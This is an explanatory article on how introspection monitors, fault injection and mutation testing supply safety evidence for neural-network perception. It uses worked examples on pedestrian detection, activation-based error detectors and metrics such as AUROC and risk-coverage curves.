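# Introspection, Fault Injection and Mutation Testing as Evidence for the Safety of Neural Networks

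## What are introspection, fault injection and mutation testing, and what is each meant to show?

Introspection, fault injection and mutation testing are three ways to gather evidence about whether a neural network is reliable enough for work where a mistake can hurt someone. Introspection uses the values inside a running network to judge whether its current answer is probably wrong. Fault injection means deliberately breaking something in the hardware, the incoming data or the surrounding system and recording what happens. Mutation testing means making slightly faulty copies of a network and running its tests on them to see whether the tests detect the faults.

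Neural networks need such evidence because they get their behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer writes and a colleague can read. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs for the examples are mostly right, so no line of code contains the rule for recognising a person. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the problems this creates for safety engineers. They have no precise specification to check the network against, its answers are hard to trace to reasons, the possible inputs are far too many to test, and it can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

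In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that they built in a driving simulator. When the car's radar detects an object ahead, a neural network classifies the camera image of that object, and the car brakes if it is about to hit a pedestrian. Their hazard analysis identified two ways the system could cause harm. The network can miss a pedestrian, or it can classify something else, such as a traffic cone, as a pedestrian and make the car brake unnecessarily, which they call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed and can do almost nothing about a car that brakes by itself. Making the system brake more readily therefore reduces the risk of missing a pedestrian but increases the risk of ghost braking.

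### From image to answer

A computer represents the camera image as a grid of numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. One common choice, called ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Activations in the early layers mostly reflect raw detail in the image, while those in later layers have more to do with what the image shows.

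The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the logits are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the probability of class *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …)

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the standard measure of the network's confidence.

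Suppose the image shows a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van, and the logits are 6 for "traffic cone", 3 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "animal". The exponentials are about 403, 20 and 3, so the probabilities are roughly 95%, 5% and 1%. The network has misclassified a person as a cone with 95% confidence, even though the arithmetic is correct. Much of that confidence comes from the exponential, which makes one class about twenty times as probable as another when their logits differ by 3. Softmax also divides the full 100% among the classes on its list, even if the object belongs to none of them.

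In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it random noise. Its average MSP was 91% on the noise and 86% on the real digits that it got wrong. A high MSP on its own is thus poor evidence that an answer is right. It is still some evidence, because wrong answers in the same experiments tended to have a lower MSP than right ones, and the measure has proved surprisingly hard to improve on.

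Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 5 from each logit in the example gives 1, −2 and −4 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, argued that the lost information is useful. If all the logits are low, the earlier layers may have found few of the patterns they learned to detect. That would be a reason to doubt the prediction, but it could not be seen from the probabilities.

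### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. The usual reference for these terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is a departure from correct service that a user of the system could observe. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

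In the braking system, a worn memory chip might flip one binary digit of a stored weight. This fault stays dormant until the network uses the weight and computes a wrong activation, which is an error. If the error makes the car drive on towards a person, that is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. In the braking system, ReLU may turn both the correct total and the corrupted one into zero, or "pedestrian" may still have the highest logit.

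What counts as a failure depends on how the system is defined. A wrong class is a failure of the network, but for the car it is an error inside one component and may do no harm if it is brief. Borg and colleagues allow for brief errors by requiring that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a nearby pedestrian in at most one image. Ferreira and colleagues also distinguish errors by their effect, contrasting missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road with labelling a tree as a street lamp, which might not alter the car's behaviour.

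These terms are not used the same way everywhere, so anyone comparing documents should check the definitions first. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), for example, follows a software engineering standard in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the manifestation of an error, which roughly reverses the order.

All of this starts with something broken, but a network can also fail when no component has malfunctioned. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that was trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. If it misses one of them, the memory is sound and every weight has exactly the value that training gave it, but the network is not good enough for the situation.

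This is called a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the term covers both gaps in the specification and limits in what the technology can do. The circumstance that exposes the weakness, here the winter coat, is the triggering condition. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions.

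The line between the two is sometimes hard to draw. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) places a damaged camera under ISO 26262 and fog under ISO 21448, although either can remove the same pedestrian from the image. It then uses "fault" for both, as does much of the research on perception. Bad training data is even harder to classify. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a fault, but a network trained on bad data can look exactly like one that is merely not good enough. The distinction is still worth keeping, because protection against broken hardware does not help the person in the winter coat.

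### Three questions for an engineer

Introspection is meant to show, while the car is on the road, whether a network's output is likely to be wrong. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) treat the word as autonomous-systems researchers' term for run-time monitoring. Ferreira and colleagues, however, use it for methods that predict trouble from the input images, and put methods that read hidden layers in a separate category. Here it means using the network's internal values, such as activations or logits.

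In introspection, a separate component called the monitor computes a score from the network's internal values, without access to the right answer, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The monitor doesn't correct errors, so the car needs a plan for responding to an alarm. According to Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023), the system can hand control to the driver or, at higher levels of automation, carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a handover is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

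Fault injection is meant to show what happens if something breaks. Engineers mostly use it before release, when a bad result won't kill anyone. For the braking system, they might flip bits in the stored weights, black out part of the image or delay the camera's frames. They then check whether the network still recognises pedestrians and whether the built-in protections catch the fault. Yu and colleagues describe both aims, observing the system's behaviour and validating its tolerance of faults. The results show what follows from a particular fault but not how often that fault occurs, and they cover only the faults that somebody thought to inject.

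Engineers can also use fault injection to test a monitor. They corrupt some images, run the network on them and count how many of the resulting mistakes the monitor flags.

Mutation testing evaluates a network's tests, rather than the network itself, by checking whether they would detect a faulty network. It is also done before release. *DeepMutation* (2018) describes the procedure that software engineers already used for ordinary programs. They run the tests on the original program and keep those that it passes. They then make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault, and run the same tests on them. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, so a test set that kills 40 out of 50 scores 80%.

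In *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025) count a classifier mutant as killed by a test image if the original network classifies the image correctly and the mutant does not. For example, the pedestrian network might have been trained on images taken by day and by night but tested only on daylight images. If an engineer creates a mutant by training a copy without the night images, the copy may be useless after dark and still pass every test. The mutant's survival shows a gap in the test set, which the engineer can fix by adding night images.

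This is a pre-training mutation because the change came before training. A post-training mutation alters the trained network directly, for instance by adding noise to its weights, and requires no retraining.

A high mutation score shows only that the tests are good. Ghanbari and Tavakkol note that mutation analysis does not directly find bugs, and a bad network can have an excellent test set. Yu and colleagues class mutation testing as a kind of fault injection. Both involve deliberately introducing a defect, but the engineer learns something different from each. Although mutation testing is done in the laboratory, Ferreira and colleagues mention monitors that randomly mutate a network during operation and check whether its answer stays stable.

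### Counting alarms

This example uses invented figures to illustrate how to judge a monitor. The pedestrian network produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the monitor gives each output a high, medium or low suspicion score.

| Suspicion score | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 70 | 198 |
| Medium | 20 | 792 |
| Low | 10 | 8,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags. If it flags every output with a high or medium score, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong outputs, a recall of 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 990 of 9,900, or 10%. If the engineer raises the threshold so that the monitor flags only outputs with high scores, the false alarm rate drops to 2% and recall drops to 70%.

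Recall and the false alarm rate both change with the threshold, so researchers want a single number that does not depend on it. They plot recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and take the area under it, the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. For the table, the AUROC is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.45, or about 0.93.

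Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which anything above 0.90 is excellent. The monitor is excellent by that scale, yet at the lower threshold 990 of its 1,080 alarms are false, or eleven in every twelve. SMIRK has to process at least ten images a second. At that speed 10,000 images take less than 17 minutes, so the driver would get about one false alarm per second. Even at the higher threshold, nearly three in four alarms are false.

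Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so false alarms on even a small share of them add up to a large number. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead in this situation. They prefer to plot recall against precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* argues the opposite, counting it as a strength that the ROC curve does not depend on how rare the errors are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong and the monitor's rates stayed the same, half of its alarms would be genuine, but the AUROC would still be 0.93.

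AUROC is a reasonable way to compare how well two monitors rank outputs, but a poor way to decide whether either should be used in a car, because that decision depends on the error rate and the number of alarms. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was wrong on 1.7% of its test images, and MSP picked out those errors with an AUROC of 0.97. However, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, was only 0.48.

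### Safety cases

To show that a system is safe, someone has to argue from figures like these in a document called a safety case. Koopman and Widen, following UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It starts with a broad claim, for example that the car brakes for pedestrians and nothing else, and divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support or undermine.

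Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian network. One of its narrower claims is that the network misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The method they followed requires 34 pieces of documentation, from data requirements to test results, and the case is large even though the system works only in a simulator and under tightly limited conditions. These limits are part of the safety argument, and the team insists in a footnote that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

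## How can a network's internal state show that its answer is wrong?

A monitor does not have the right answer, so it can flag a mistake only if mistakes leave some trace inside the network. The monitor can look for this trace in the logits, which are closest to the output. Researchers also look in the hidden layers, where they record which neurons fire, how strongly they fire, or how far the activations lie from those of the training images. Hidden layers hold more information than the logits, but a monitor that uses them needs more access to the network and usually more data.

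### Logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10, 2 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, −3 and −4, with 99.95% for the leading class. A monitor that reads the logits can distinguish the two cases.

Aigrain and Detyniecki tested whether the difference matters in practice. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it classified 99.65% of the test images correctly. They then compared its logits on correctly classified digits with its logits on altered digits it misclassified and on images that were not digits. The average logit was clearly higher for the correctly classified digits than for any other group.

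The gap was large even for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. The highest logit averaged 16.5 on correctly classified digits, but between 3.4 and 10.8 on adversarial ones, depending on the attack. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can lower the other classes' logits more easily than it can raise the target's. The wrong class then wins with a low logit, which the softmax probabilities don't show.

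The detector, Introspection-Net, is a second, much smaller neural network. It takes the original network's logits as input and outputs a number that should be 1 if the classification is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It has three dense layers of 128 neurons each, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The original network needs no retraining.

The detector was trained on 5,000 ordinary images and 700 examples of each kind of failure. A repeat of the experiment used a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The table gives the AUROC of the network's own confidence (MSP) and of Introspection-Net for each kind of failure. BIM, FGSM and DeepFool are methods for making adversarial images.

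| Kind of failure | MNIST: MSP | MNIST: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10: MSP | CIFAR-10: Introspection-Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors on the network's own kind of image | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.676 | 0.698 |
| Adversarial (BIM) | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 0.856 | 0.979 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| Adversarial (DeepFool) | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
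| Uniform noise | 0.212 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.999 |
| Images from the other collection | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.926 | 0.997 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.937 | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.991 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. The MNIST network was usually more confident about pure noise than about digits it classified correctly, and Introspection-Net removed that problem completely. Introspection-Net did worse than MSP on the DeepFool images made from CIFAR-10, because the network's average confidence on those images was only 54%, low enough for MSP to detect them.

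The first row matters most for a pedestrian detector, and the improvement there is small. With thresholds set so that each monitor flags 5% of correct outputs, Introspection-Net catches 64% of the errors on MNIST and MSP catches 65%. On CIFAR-10, Introspection-Net catches 25% and MSP catches 22%.

The near-perfect scores lower in the table are for kinds of failure that Aigrain and Detyniecki had also used to train the detector. A score of 1.000 on Gaussian noise shows that the detector can recognise Gaussian noise after training on 700 examples, but it doesn't show whether the detector can recognise kinds of failure left out of its training. They name the need for such training as one of the method's main drawbacks.

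Even the errors in the first row are artificial. A network that is right 99.65% of the time makes about 35 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images, which is too few to train a detector. Aigrain and Detyniecki therefore pasted a black square covering a sixteenth of the image onto test digits and kept those that the network then misread. They also generated the CIFAR-10 errors. A digit with a piece missing may affect the network differently from a badly written one, so the results could be better or worse on natural mistakes.

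This design can work well when the kind of failure is narrow. In the more recent *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained small networks to read logits and detect misclassifications caused by a flipped bit in a stored parameter. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 across five image classifiers. One example suggests that these errors are detectable because they produce unusual logits. A flipped bit made a digit classifier read a 5 as a 7, but the logit for 6 was among the highest, whereas it is normally the lowest for real sevens.

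However, Cano-Páez and colleagues used only images that the undamaged network classifies correctly. Their detector learned the signs of damage. An engineer can't use its scores to learn about the undamaged network's own mistakes, such as classifying the half-hidden pedestrian in the earlier example as a traffic cone, because the study didn't measure them.

Logits also leave out part of what the preceding layer computed. In Aigrain and Detyniecki's MNIST network, that layer has 128 neurons, and the ten logits are weighted sums of their activations. Ten sums cannot determine 128 numbers, so the activations can vary in at least 118 independent directions without changing any logit. MSP captures even less. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that in one image classifier with 768 activations in its last hidden layer, small changes to those activations affect MSP in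 only one direction. A monitor that uses only MSP therefore misses any sign of a mistake in the other 767 directions, though much of the variation there may be irrelevant to whether the answer is right.

In *Introspective Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) use the weights of the network's last layer. If the network answers "traffic cone", their method calculates how those weights would have to change if the right label were "pedestrian", and does the same for every other class. Each calculation gives a gradient, which would normally guide training, but the method leaves the weights unchanged. A second, small network uses the gradients to produce a new classification.

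According to the paper's analysis, this method adds nothing when the input resembles the training data. It helps on noisy images, where the paper reports 4% more robustness and 42% less calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy). The method mainly serves to improve the answer, but an engineer could also treat disagreement between the two classifications as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

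### Patterns of firing neurons

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) take a hidden layer near the output and record a 1 for each neuron whose activation is above zero and a 0 for each neuron that ReLU has set to zero. This late in the network, the pattern of 1s and 0s is a rough record of which features the network found in the image.

To build the monitor, they run the training images through the trained network again and store the pattern of each correctly classified image under its class. In use, the monitor takes the pattern from a new image and looks for it under the class the network chose. If it finds no match, it warns that the decision has no precedent in the training data. In one example, a network labels a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern is not among those stored for cars.

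Requiring an exact match would cause too many warnings, because forty neurons can produce about a trillion patterns and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept any pattern within a Hamming distance of γ from a stored one, meaning that the two differ in at most γ positions. They call the stored patterns and their accepted neighbours the network's comfort zone for that class.

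Suppose the layer has four neurons and every traffic cone in the training data produced the pattern 1100 or 1101. The network labels three new images as cones.

| New pattern | Distance to nearest stored pattern | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 0101 | 1 | warn | accept | accept | accept |
| 0011 | 3 | warn | warn | warn | accept |

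Four neurons have 16 possible patterns. The comfort zone contains 2 of them at γ = 0, 8 at γ = 1, 14 at γ = 2 and all 16 at γ = 3, so at γ = 3 the monitor can never give a warning. If the third image is really a half-hidden pedestrian, the monitor catches the mistake at a threshold γ of 2 or less.

Cheng and colleagues tried three thresholds on an MNIST network that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images (labelled images kept out of training). They report how many images triggered a warning and what share of those images the network had misclassified. Recall and the false alarm rate can be calculated from these figures.

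| γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were genuine | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 triples the share of warnings that are genuine, but the monitor then misses more than three quarters of the errors it caught at γ = 0. At SMIRK's minimum speed of ten images a second, the same rates would mean about 41 false alarms a minute at γ = 0 and two or three at γ = 2. Cheng and colleagues recommend raising γ until a warning is likely to mean a misclassification, which puts avoiding false alarms ahead of catching errors. That may suit a development team looking for signs that the network needs updating, but it is harder to defend if a missed warning could lead to a death.

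They also argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical detector, because any pattern it reports as unseen is certain to be new. This is true, but a new pattern doesn't mean that the network's answer is wrong. Even at γ = 2, the network was right in about two thirds of the cases that triggered a warning.

In practice, the binary decision diagram that stores the patterns can handle only roughly 200 neurons. For a network that recognises German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for the stop sign only. It used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer, those with the most influence on the output.

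*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that can learn from a network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, whereas a list of stored patterns describes only correct answers. The tool fits a decision tree to activations from both kinds of answer. Each path through the tree is a rule made of simple conditions, such as one neuron's activation being above 0.7 and another's below 3.86. At run time, the tool uses the tree to label each new answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

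One such rule for an MNIST network covered 54 training images, all of them misclassified. On new images it found 30% of the errors, and 80% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The approach did much worse on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues had 97 misclassified images of cars and trucks, with 263,168 activations for each. The rule for errors was never wrong on the training images, but on the test images it found only 8% of the errors, and most of the answers it flagged were correct. With so many activations and so few errors, some conditions will separate wrong answers from right ones by chance.

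The tool can also prove certain rules mathematically. In 15 seconds it proved that the MNIST network labels every input in a certain region as a 5. The proof doesn't show that the label is correct, because a badly written 6 in the same region would also get the label 5.

### Ranges of activation

On/off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron fires. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records, for each class, the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the correctly classified training images. Together, these ranges form a box, which is a rectangle for two neurons and its higher-dimensional equivalent for more. The monitor accepts an answer if the activations fall inside the box for the class the network chose.

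Their worked example has two neurons and two classes, here called A and B. The training inputs in class A have activations from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. For class B the ranges are 0.30 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51. Suppose the network assigns a new input to class B although its activations are 0.02 and 0.33. Both neurons fire, as they do for every training input in B, so an on/off monitor accepts the answer. The box monitor rejects it because the first neuron's activation of 0.02 is far below class B's minimum of 0.30.

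If the training images of a class fall into separate groups, a single box around all of them also covers the empty space between the groups. Henzinger and colleagues first sort the activations into clusters and give each cluster its own box. They can then enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. In a test with five digits the network had been trained on and five it had not, making the boxes 9% larger was enough to eliminate false alarms, though larger boxes also contain more of the unfamiliar digits. They determined the 9% figure from the test images, so new images could still cause false alarms.

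Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron, which makes the method fast. On MNIST, the monitor checked four layers for 10,000 images in about 2 seconds. The on/off method took 17 seconds with one layer, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

Boxes also guarantee that every warning is genuine, provided they already contain everything the known classes can produce. That condition is hard to meet, and an engineer can rarely know whether it holds. The traffic sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, and the original boxes were too tight, so Henzinger and colleagues had to use coarser clusters and make the boxes 10% larger.

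Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, build monitors from incorrect decisions as well as correct ones. Before release, an engineer can therefore check whether the regions for correct and incorrect decisions largely overlap. If they do, the layer does not separate the two, and adjusting the boxes will not help much.

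### Distance from the training data

A box gives a yes or a no and treats each neuron separately, whereas distance methods give a score, and some also account for how neurons vary together. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) models the activations of each class as a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in many dimensions. Each class has its own average, *μ*ᵢ, but all classes share one covariance matrix, *Σ*, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons rise and fall together.

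If *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for a new image *x*, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *i* is

*d*ᵢ²(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ)

The monitor calculates this for every class and uses the smallest result as its suspicion score. The matrix *Σ*⁻¹ rescales the differences, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly vary.

Suppose images of traffic cones produce an average activation of 5 on one neuron, with a standard deviation of 2, and an average of 2 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the two vary independently. An image with activations 8 and 2 is 3 units from the average, which is 1.5 standard deviations, so *d*² is 2.25. An image with activations 5 and 3.5 is only 1.5 units away, but that is 3 standard deviations, so *d*² is 9. The second image is therefore more suspicious, although it is closer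 in ordinary distance.

Lee and colleagues also combine distances from several layers, because early layers sometimes separate unfamiliar images better than late ones. They tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. MSP had an AUROC of 0.899 and the basic distance score had 0.939. Combining layers raised this to 0.984, and also adjusting each image slightly before scoring raised it to 0.991. They learned the weight for each layer from validation examples.

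They chose Gaussians because, if the activations were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the form that softmax produces. But a softmax classifier can also have activations that are distributed in other ways. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to the activations of each class and found that they were not Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the overall size of the activations varies much more than the Gaussian model assumes, so unfamiliar images with small activations systematically pass as familiar.

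Sun and colleagues store the activations of all the training images and measure how far a new image's activations are from their *k*-th nearest neighbour, without assuming that the activations' distribution has any particular shape. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they used *k* = 50, which makes the score less sensitive to one or two odd training images that happen to be close. They set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, which requires no examples of unfamiliar ones. On the same network, the monitor wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images, averaged over five sets, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis score.

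The method works well only if each list of activations is first divided by its Euclidean length. Activations of 3 and 4 have length 5, so they become 0.6 and 0.8. Activations of 0.3 and 0.4 have length 0.5, so they become 0.6 and 0.8 too. *Mahalanobis++* applies the same step to the Mahalanobis score and reports consistent improvements.

This is a little surprising, because dividing by the length discards the overall level of the activations, and Aigrain and Detyniecki criticized softmax for doing something similar. The findings are compatible because weak activations can be a sign of a wrong answer even if a distance score handles them badly. It may do so because weak activations can lie closer to a class average than strong ones do. A monitor that needs both the direction and the level of the activations could measure the level separately.

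*Coloring the Black Box* (Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019) uses more of the network than any of these methods. It joins all 2,400 activations from a digit classifier with twelve hidden layers of 200 neurons into one list. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it, reduces the list to a point on a map. Another small network learns to estimate the classifier's error from the point's position.

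Images of the same class form clusters on the map, and misclassified images tend to lie at the fringes, where the clusters are less clearly defined. This is an appealing explanation of why introspection should work, but Pardo and colleagues describe their networks as experimental and illustrative, and for a CIFAR-10 classifier they used only the last few layers.

### What each method needs

The choice of method often depends on which parts of the network and what data an engineer can access. A supplier may give access to a network's logits but not its hidden layers, or may withhold the training images. Labelled mistakes are scarce for any network good enough to consider using.

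| Method | Access to the network | Data needed | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on logits | Logits | Labelled correct and wrong answers, including each kind of failure | Kinds of failure absent from its training |
| On/off patterns | A hidden ReLU layer | Labelled training images, and a validation set to choose γ | Mistakes with a pattern close to one stored for the chosen class |
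| Learned rules | A hidden layer | Correct and wrong answers, preferably many of each | Mistakes unlike those behind the rules |
| Ranges | One or more hidden layers | Labelled training images | Mistakes inside a box, including new combinations of ordinary values |
| Mahalanobis distance | One or more hidden layers | Labelled training images, and validation examples if it combines layers | Mistakes close to the average of any class |
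| Nearest neighbours | The last hidden layer | Stored activations for the training images, without labels | Mistakes close to enough training images of any class |
| Map of all activations | All hidden layers, or most of them | Training images and the network's error on each | Mistakes in the middle of a cluster |

Pattern and range monitors compare an image with the class that the network chose, but the two distance scores measure how close it is to training data from any class. If the network labels a pedestrian as a traffic cone but the activations are close to the average for pedestrians, the Mahalanobis score is low and the monitor gives no warning, even though the nearest class is "pedestrian". Lee and colleagues found that choosing the nearest class average is about as accurate as using softmax, so the two will usually agree, but an engineer could add a check for cases where they don't.

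### Mistakes with familiar activations

All of these methods fail when an input the network gets wrong produces the same activations as one it gets right. For example, a network that distinguishes cones from pedestrians by colour and stripes may respond to a crouching road worker in an orange jacket with reflective stripes exactly as it does to a cone. The logits are high, the pattern is in the comfort zone, the values are inside the box and the nearest neighbours are all cones. No calculation on a layer's activations can separate two images that produce the same activations there. A monitor with access to an earlier layer might still be able to separate them.

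Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated this with a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They gave it pictures of dogs and tried to pick them out with the Mahalanobis score, which achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it had not learned features that separate them, and the activations for the two animals overlapped heavily.

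Larger networks learn more features, which reduces the problem but has not removed it. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor could not do this because nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance. On a difficult set of unfamiliar objects, the classifier's error stayed above 5% even with activations from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their classifier could only draw a straight boundary and a more flexible one might do better.

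Scores based on logits have the same problem, because the logits are calculated from the same activations. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, MSP and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to existing methods detecting the absence of familiar features but not the presence of unfamiliar ones. The crouching worker has the stripes of a cone but also has hands. If hands never helped the network distinguish its classes, training will have given them small weights, so the last layer largely suppresses them. *COSTARR* therefore uses the activations both before and after those weights are applied, and its tests show a significant improvement in recognising unknown classes.

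Monitors also raise false alarms about correct answers. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers, contain several objects but have only one label. Li and colleagues found that networks were less certain about these photographs, even though the photographs came from the same source as the training data. The uncertainty scores barely distinguished them from images of unknown objects, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

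Most of the distance and range methods were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers. A network trained on summer images may still recognise most pedestrians in winter coats, so a monitor that flags every coat will produce mainly false alarms. It may also miss a pedestrian in summer clothes whom the network has mistaken for a cone, because the image is familiar. According to Shin and Kim, distance scores designed for unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than plain MSP at detecting a classifier's ordinary mistakes.

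## Do internal signals detect mistakes better than the network's own confidence?

Every classifier already computes its maximum softmax probability (MSP), so using it to detect mistakes takes no extra computation. A monitor that reads hidden layers is worth adding only if it finds mistakes that MSP misses. In most published comparisons, it finds few or none. The clearest exception involves a network that outputs no confidence for the answer being checked.

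### Risk and coverage

Suppose a system acts only on predictions whose confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions it acts on, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

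The table follows five predictions, which the system accepts one at a time, from most to least confident. The retrained network is the same classifier after a change in training meant to improve its confidence scores.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Original network: newest answer | Risk | Retrained network: newest answer | Risk |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 20% | correct | 0% | correct | 0% |
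| 2 | 40% | correct | 0% | correct | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | wrong | 33% | wrong | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | correct | 25% | wrong | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | wrong | 40% | wrong | 60% |

The original network's AURC is the average of its five risks, (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40) / 5, or about 0.20. The retrained network also gets the fourth prediction wrong, which worsens its AURC to about 0.29 but improves its AUROC. In the original network, one mistake ranks above a correct answer, so five of the six possible pairs of a mistake and a correct answer are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. Retraining turns that correct answer into a mistake, so every mistake now ranks below every correct answer, and the AUROC rises to a perfect 1.

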